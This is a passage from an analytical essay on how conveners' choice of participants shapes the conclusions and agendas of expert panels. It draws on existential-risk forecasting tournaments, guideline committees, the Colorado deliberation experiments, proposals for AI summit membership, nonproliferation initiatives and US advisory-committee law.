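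Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006) reviewed the subject for the WHO in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* and also concluded that a panel's composition affects its recommendations. But they quote an earlier review's finding that the choice of particular individuals has "some, but not a great deal, of influence on outcome". If the same is true of technology meetings, Berg's decision to recruit mainly from molecular biology mattered more than which molecular biologists he picked. Fretheim and colleagues found no studies of public health panels, which would more closely resemble the meetings on pathogens.

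A narrow assignment can leave the same gap as a narrow panel. *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 British guidelines, each mainly about one condition. The guidelines mentioned 30 per cent of the possible pairings with a second condition in the same organ system, but only 7 per cent of those with a condition elsewhere in the body. The committees' membership might explain this gap, since on the median committee about 40 per cent of members were specialists in the relevant field and 15 per cent were generalists. But the committees had been asked about one disease, which could explain both the gap and the choice of specialists. Clinical trials also often exclude people who have several diseases, which may have contributed to the gap.

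### Six per cent or one per cent

Membership may matter more when there is no trial to consult. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were experts on these threats, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts and then discussed them with others of the same type. The organisers then merged expert and superforecaster groups for further discussion and asked everyone for new forecasts.

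The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the rows on AI come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which quotes The Economist.

| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
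| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants sought evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody would soon prove them wrong about the distant future. People who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

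The choice of experts probably widened the gap. According to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted under the announcement, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider human extinction an urgent concern. Another reader pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may also have been unusual.

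Participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the organisers scored 38 of the 172 questions, those whose answers were known by then. Experts working within their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

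Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with people's views on extinction. A convener therefore couldn't have used it to decide which group to trust about 2100, although the choice would have changed the headline estimate sixfold.

### What a single replacement can do to a median

In April and May 2023 the same organisers tried again with 22 people, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the worried participants. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial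 collaboration on AI risk*. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

Suppose that each of the 11 sceptics says 0.12 per cent and each of the 11 worried participants says 20 per cent. The median and the mean are then both about 10.1 per cent. If the convener replaces one worried participant with a sceptic, the median falls to 0.12 per cent, but the mean falls only to 9.2 per cent. One invitation can therefore decide the official estimate of a divided panel, but only if the organisers report the median.

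The wording of the question also had a large effect. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as very low human well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. Those figures are fairly close, whereas the same 22 people looked deeply divided on the organisers' other question.

### Newer forecasts from a wider panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* compares how computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists answered questions about AI progress. Experts disagreed widely with one another, but their professions did not explain why. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between professions showed a statistically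 significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20.

This is some of the best evidence that economists can't be counted on to doubt AI, or industry researchers to promote it. Inviting one person from each profession might therefore add little variety of opinion. But the panel was forecasting how fast AI would advance, not recommending policy. Economists and AI researchers could expect the same future and still want different rules.

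The superforecasters have also moved closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their estimates of AI's importance within nine months, the superforecasters by about twice as much, and that their answers had become nearly identical. AI progress may have brought the groups closer together, which four months of argument in 2022 did not. They may still disagree about extinction, since people can expect AI to be important without expecting it to kill everyone.

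In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). This time the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, though about a much smaller disaster than extinction. A meeting of ordinary citizens might therefore start out less worried about AI accidents than a meeting of specialists, whereas both Berg and his critics tended to assume the opposite about the public and recombinant DNA.

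The organisers also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. An earlier study of 46 biology and biosecurity experts, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, had a similar result. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent when they assumed that AI models had gained certain abilities.

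In both surveys, adding an assumption to the question raised the same people's estimates fivefold, almost as much as the gap between the two groups' 2022 estimates of AI catastrophe. A convener who tells participants to assume rapid progress can raise the apparent risk without changing the guest list.

People sometimes converge when they see concrete evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters considered how far AI models might help novices with laboratory biology. The range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they learned the results of a randomised trial and saw each other's forecasts. They received both at once, so the trial results may not explain all of the narrowing.

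### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Argument between opposing camps changed little in 2022, but discussion among people who already agree can shift their views a good deal. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a study from the summer of 2005, in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They met in ten groups, mostly of six people, drawn either from Boulder, a mainly liberal city, or from Colorado Springs, a mainly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative.

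The members of each camp also came to agree more with one another. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that this was true even of opinions they gave anonymously, so people were not just keeping quiet to please the group. A unanimous statement from a like-minded meeting may therefore result partly from the meeting itself, and its strength is a poor guide to what the participants would have said separately.

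The experiment never put liberals and conservatives in the same group, so it doesn't show what a mixed group would have done. The participants discussed politics rather than a technical hazard, and the researchers chose the three subjects, so the experiment is evidence about how a guest list affects conclusions but not about which risks reach the agenda.

The guest list may help to explain the enthusiasm for mirror bacteria at the 2019 workshop. It explains the later group less well, because most of its members began as sceptics. They had also asked specialists to disprove the danger, rather than comparing opinions with people who already agreed.

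### Matching verdicts, returning subjects and open meetings

Cambridge is the strongest evidence against the importance of the guest list, because its residents reached nearly the same verdict as the scientists. The public members of the NIH committee also did not stop the rules from being loosened. But the Cambridge board added monitoring of workers' health, so Cambridge is weaker evidence that the guest list has no effect on the agenda. The two medical panels also reached similar verdicts on the questions they shared, but their lists of questions differed.

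Excluded subjects often came back, and Schattschneider's argument suggests that a convener can rarely keep a question out of politics for good. NIH's committee discussed biological weapons seven years after Asilomar, and most of the world's governments adopted a nuclear weapons ban that the security summits had never considered. A president halted funding for dangerous pathogen research nine years after the NSABB had declined to list experiments that nobody should do.

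A delay of seven or nine years still matters, because laboratories get built in the meantime and institutions grow around the accepted measures. The subjects also returned to bodies that could not always do what the first meeting might have done. The nuclear ban, for example, has no nuclear-armed members. But the original guest lists were not responsible for the whole delay, since the nuclear-armed states attended the security summits and did not want to discuss disarmament there.

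Large meetings provide the clearest evidence that openness does not guarantee attention to a major risk. The New Delhi declaration has no passage on severe risks, and participants at the Asilomar anniversary said little about gain-of-function research. However, most visitors in New Delhi had no part in writing the declaration, so that case is better evidence of their level of involvement than of what a varied group would have written.

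### Which route has the best support

Knowledge is the best supported of the four routes from selection to agenda. The medical panels had the same data, yet a patient raised a point that ten gastroenterologists had not. Some of the biologists who had liked the idea of mirror bacteria turned against it after immunologists and others examined the danger. At Asilomar, one question from Ephraim Anderson showed that the plasmid group lacked experience with epidemic organisms. In each case we can identify what the missing people knew and how it affected the discussion.

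The evidence for self-interest is broader but harder to interpret. The studies of medical specialties consistently show that specialists prefer their own procedures, but familiarity could also explain this. Cambridge and the mirror bacteria group are both hard to explain by self-interest alone.

Consent mattered at the nuclear summits, where governments kept contentious subjects out of texts that everyone had to accept. But gift baskets let willing governments make commitments without everyone's agreement, even though the guest list stayed the same, so much of this effect came from the decision rule. The guests' ability to carry out a decision could explain almost every row of the opening table: biologists chose containment, companies accepted voluntary testing, and governments promised to move their own uranium. The rival explanation fits these cases equally well, because a convener who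 wants a particular measure will invite the people who can deliver it.

The forecasting studies suggest an influence that the four routes do not fully cover. When no available evidence can settle a question, participants' prior opinions can survive months of good argument. A convener who chooses a panel on human extinction then also determines much of its answer, even if every guest is well informed and has nothing to gain.

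The convener's purpose explains the limits of most agendas better than the guest list does. The treatment of weapons in 1975 and disarmament in 2010, and the change of subject after Bletchley, all depended mainly on what the hosts wanted to discuss. The guest list has more influence within those limits, over which hazards people notice and which safeguards they think of. Berg could have invited a dozen specialists in gut infection to Asilomar without changing its scope. But they might have asked in 1975 whether the laboratory strain could cause an epidemic, as their colleagues did at Falmouth in 1977.

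## Ways of choosing participants and what each gives up

Berg, the White House and the British government chose their own guests. In their 2025 memo on the AI summits, Velasco and colleagues compare this method with three others.

| Rule | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The host decides | Quick decisions, and guests who suit the host's agenda | Continuity between summits, and some trust if the choice looks biased |
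| Membership by criteria | Steady members, focused talks and a clear path for others to join | The views of states that don't qualify |
| A core group plus the host's guests | Continuity, with room for new voices | Some harmony, if members and guests resent each other |
| Open to all states | The broadest legitimacy | Easy decisions, and often ambitious ones |

None of these rules determines what participants will discuss. Velasco and colleagues treat the agenda as a separate choice and would have three successive hosts set it together. Otherwise, a host could invite every country and still write the programme alone.

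Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Astha Kapoor and Tim Davies, who organise research on public participation in AI, complained in the Deccan Herald that communities are often asked for input but rarely given authority, and that "participation without power is performance." Some participants also needed help to attend. *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* (2026) reports that the Global Network Initiative and its Indian partner supported travel to New Delhi for four dozen academics and civil society experts.

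### Two tracks for the AI summits

Velasco and colleagues recommend splitting the summits into two tracks. In Track 1, leading AI states would discuss how to govern the most advanced systems, including cross-border risks. The leading AI companies would join them, perhaps as observers. In Track 2, a wider group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public and how it might affect society.

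The criteria for Track 1 could include a country's AI capabilities, its experts, its regulations and its legal authority over companies that build the most advanced systems. The memo suggests 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

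Thirteen of the 28 governments and blocs that Britain invited to Bletchley are not on that list, including all the African and Latin American ones. The list omits Kenya, although it belongs to the network of AI testing institutes, and Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit. Under the memo's plan, only Track 1 members could bid to host.

One objection to separate tracks is that a catastrophe would spread beyond the countries that built the system. Rwanda could discuss AI's benefits in Track 2, but it would have no seat in Track 1, where governments would decide how much risk of an AI-assisted pandemic to accept. The states and companies in Track 1 would also have the most to gain from further development.

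Velasco and colleagues answer that a smaller group can reach agreement more easily, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. The first point has some force, since only a few governments can order a leading developer to test or withhold a model. The second is weaker, because they also argue that no other forum is devoted to the most capable systems. The UN's Global Dialogue has since given every state a place to raise the subject, but participants don't have to act on it.

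There is also little evidence that decisions on catastrophic risk require a narrow group. The Seoul summit included as wide a group as Bletchley, and governments there still agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. But agreeing to enforce those thresholds would have been much harder, and a wide group might well have failed to do it.

The wider group would have little control over the questions in either track. Track 1 countries would set their own agenda, the host would set the agenda for Track 2, and a committee of Track 1 members could propose whom to invite to Track 2. Letting Track 2 countries add items to the Track 1 agenda, even without a vote, would answer part of the objection and have few drawbacks. In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues argued again for two tracks, saying that wider public engagement should not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

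### Joining by accepting a set of principles

The Proliferation Security Initiative already had the opt-in membership that Matchett preferred to the nuclear summits' invitation list. The United States started the initiative in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Any state can join by endorsing its principles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*.

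Eleven states wrote those principles. By June 2018, 105 countries and the Holy See had accepted them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018). Any state could accept them, but China, Pakistan and South Africa had not.

Joining commits a state to fairly little, since the principles are not legally binding. The United States therefore negotiated separate agreements with 11 countries on boarding ships that fly their flags. The 11 include Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest shipping registers. The results are also hard to measure. In 2006 an American official said the initiative had helped stop more than 30 shipments, but the Congressional Research Service notes that governments might have stopped them anyway.

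The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism is less open. A state must endorse its principles in a letter, and then the two co-chairs, the United States and Russia, must agree to admit it, according to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*. It still grew from 13 countries in 2006 to 90. Bulgaria, which the nuclear summits never invited, helped host one of its workshops in 2017. But the initiative depends on its co-chairs cooperating, and it paused all official meetings in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

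When membership is opt-in, the founders decide which question the group addresses. Those who come later can accept the principles or stay out. In the Proliferation Security Initiative, only 21 states coordinate the work.

### A legal duty to be fairly balanced

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the US government to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the work they have to do. Whether anyone can enforce this depends partly on the court. In *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia described the earlier decisions as "a legal quagmire". Another court refused to consider whether a set of trade committees was balanced, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that refusal in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008).

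Industry has also used the act. MARG, an industry group, feared that a flawed federal diesel study would lead to unnecessarily strict regulation. It sued over the panel reviewing the study, and a judge stopped the panel from meeting until it complied with the act, according to a later ruling by the Fifth Circuit.

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends how Americans should use vaccines. He announced the first replacements two days later, although choosing members had previously taken about two years. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the federal judge Brian Murphy found that the new committee probably broke the law. He wrote that, even on a generous reading, only six of its 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines.

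Murphy barred 13 members from serving and suspended the new committee's votes. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported that by 6 October the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. Some appeal judges doubted that Murphy had justified barring the 13 members. Enforcing balance had left the country without a working committee for more than six months, but the alternative was a committee that Murphy considered largely unqualified.

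The government's purpose explains both the new members and much of the new advice, so this case is weaker evidence than it first appears that a guest list can change a result. In December 2025 the new members voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination of newborns to individual decision when the mother had tested negative. But Kennedy had already changed the government's advice on COVID-19 vaccines in May, before he replaced any members, and in January 2026 officials cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee. The government also controlled the question, since it could bypass the committee whenever it liked.

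Murphy's interpretation of balance would not necessarily help outsiders. He looked for a range of views among people with relevant expertise, and a board of residents like Cambridge's might fail that test. He also relied on the committee's written plan for a balanced membership. In December 2025 the government stopped requiring such plans, so judges may have less to rely on in future cases.

### Conflicts of interest at the National Academies

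Since 1997, federal law has required the National Academies to try to keep people with a relevant conflict of interest off committees that advise the government. The Academies may make an exception if they decide the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it. They must also publish the names of proposed members, invite comments and seek a fairly balanced membership.

Berg's 1974 panel was an Academy committee judging the kind of experiments he was planning himself. Under the present conflict-of-interest rule, the Academy would have had to replace him or declare publicly that it could not do without him. Keeping him would have been defensible, since few other people understood the technique. But the public would have known about the conflict and might have asked who else could serve.

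A conflict-of-interest rule does not exclude people with strong opinions. Most of the people who disagreed so widely about human extinction in the forecasting tournament would have passed it. The committee also does not choose its own subject, because the Academies negotiate the question with the sponsor, often the agency that wants the advice.

### Sixty people drawn by lot

In a lottery, the convener does not choose the individual participants. Organisers usually invite people at random and then draw a panel from those who accept, adjusting it to match the population by age, sex and region. In early 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly chosen people spent three weekends discussing AI.

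A small random panel is more likely than a large one to leave out a minority group entirely. Suppose that one adult in 20 has lost work to automation. A purely random panel of 12 has a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of including none of them, compared with 5 per cent for a panel of 60. Real panels are less representative than purely random ones, because people without time or interest tend to decline.

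Rare knowledge is harder to include. If one adult in 10,000 is an immunologist, a panel of 60 adults drawn by lot will have none more than 99 per cent of the time. Such a panel would therefore probably have missed the danger of mirror bacteria unless somebody had brought in specialists as witnesses. The convener usually chooses those witnesses as well as the question, and so regains some of the influence that the lottery removed.

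A lottery among countries would make even less sense. If a summit's organisers drew 28 of the UN's 193 members at random, the chance of getting both the United States and China would be about 2 per cent.

### Bletchley under three other rules

What follows is conjecture about how the 2023 summit might have gone if Britain had kept the same scope, mainly misuse and loss of control, but had chosen participants by criteria, by opt-in or under a duty of balance.

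Under the memo's criteria, 16 governments and blocs would have attended, along with the leading companies. Eleven of the 16 took part in the actual testing agreement, and the other five are China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The discussion would probably have stayed closer to extreme risks, because the academics and campaigners who spoke about bias and democracy would not have been invited. The testing agreement might well have been harder to reach, because China would have been a full member. The 13 governments that the criteria exclude, including Rwanda's, were not part of the agreement anyway, and their absence would not have made the United States more willing to share security tests with China.

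Under an opt-in rule, attendance would have depended on the principles states had to accept. If Britain had asked them only to recognise that AI could cause catastrophic harm, the actual signatories would presumably have joined, and perhaps dozens of other states. If it had asked them to test models before release and share the results, far fewer would have come. The United States might also have stayed away, since China could have joined just by accepting the text. The members would have agreed nearly automatically, but Britain would have set the subjects by writing the principles.

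A duty to balance the guest list would have changed only who filled the non-government places. One of the roundtables dealt with AI's effects on society, so a list with no trade union would have been hard to defend. Somebody would then probably have raised the issue of algorithms dismissing workers, and the chair might have included it in the published conclusions. The chance of agreement would hardly have changed, since the same governments would have attended. Britain could have invited a union without such a rule.
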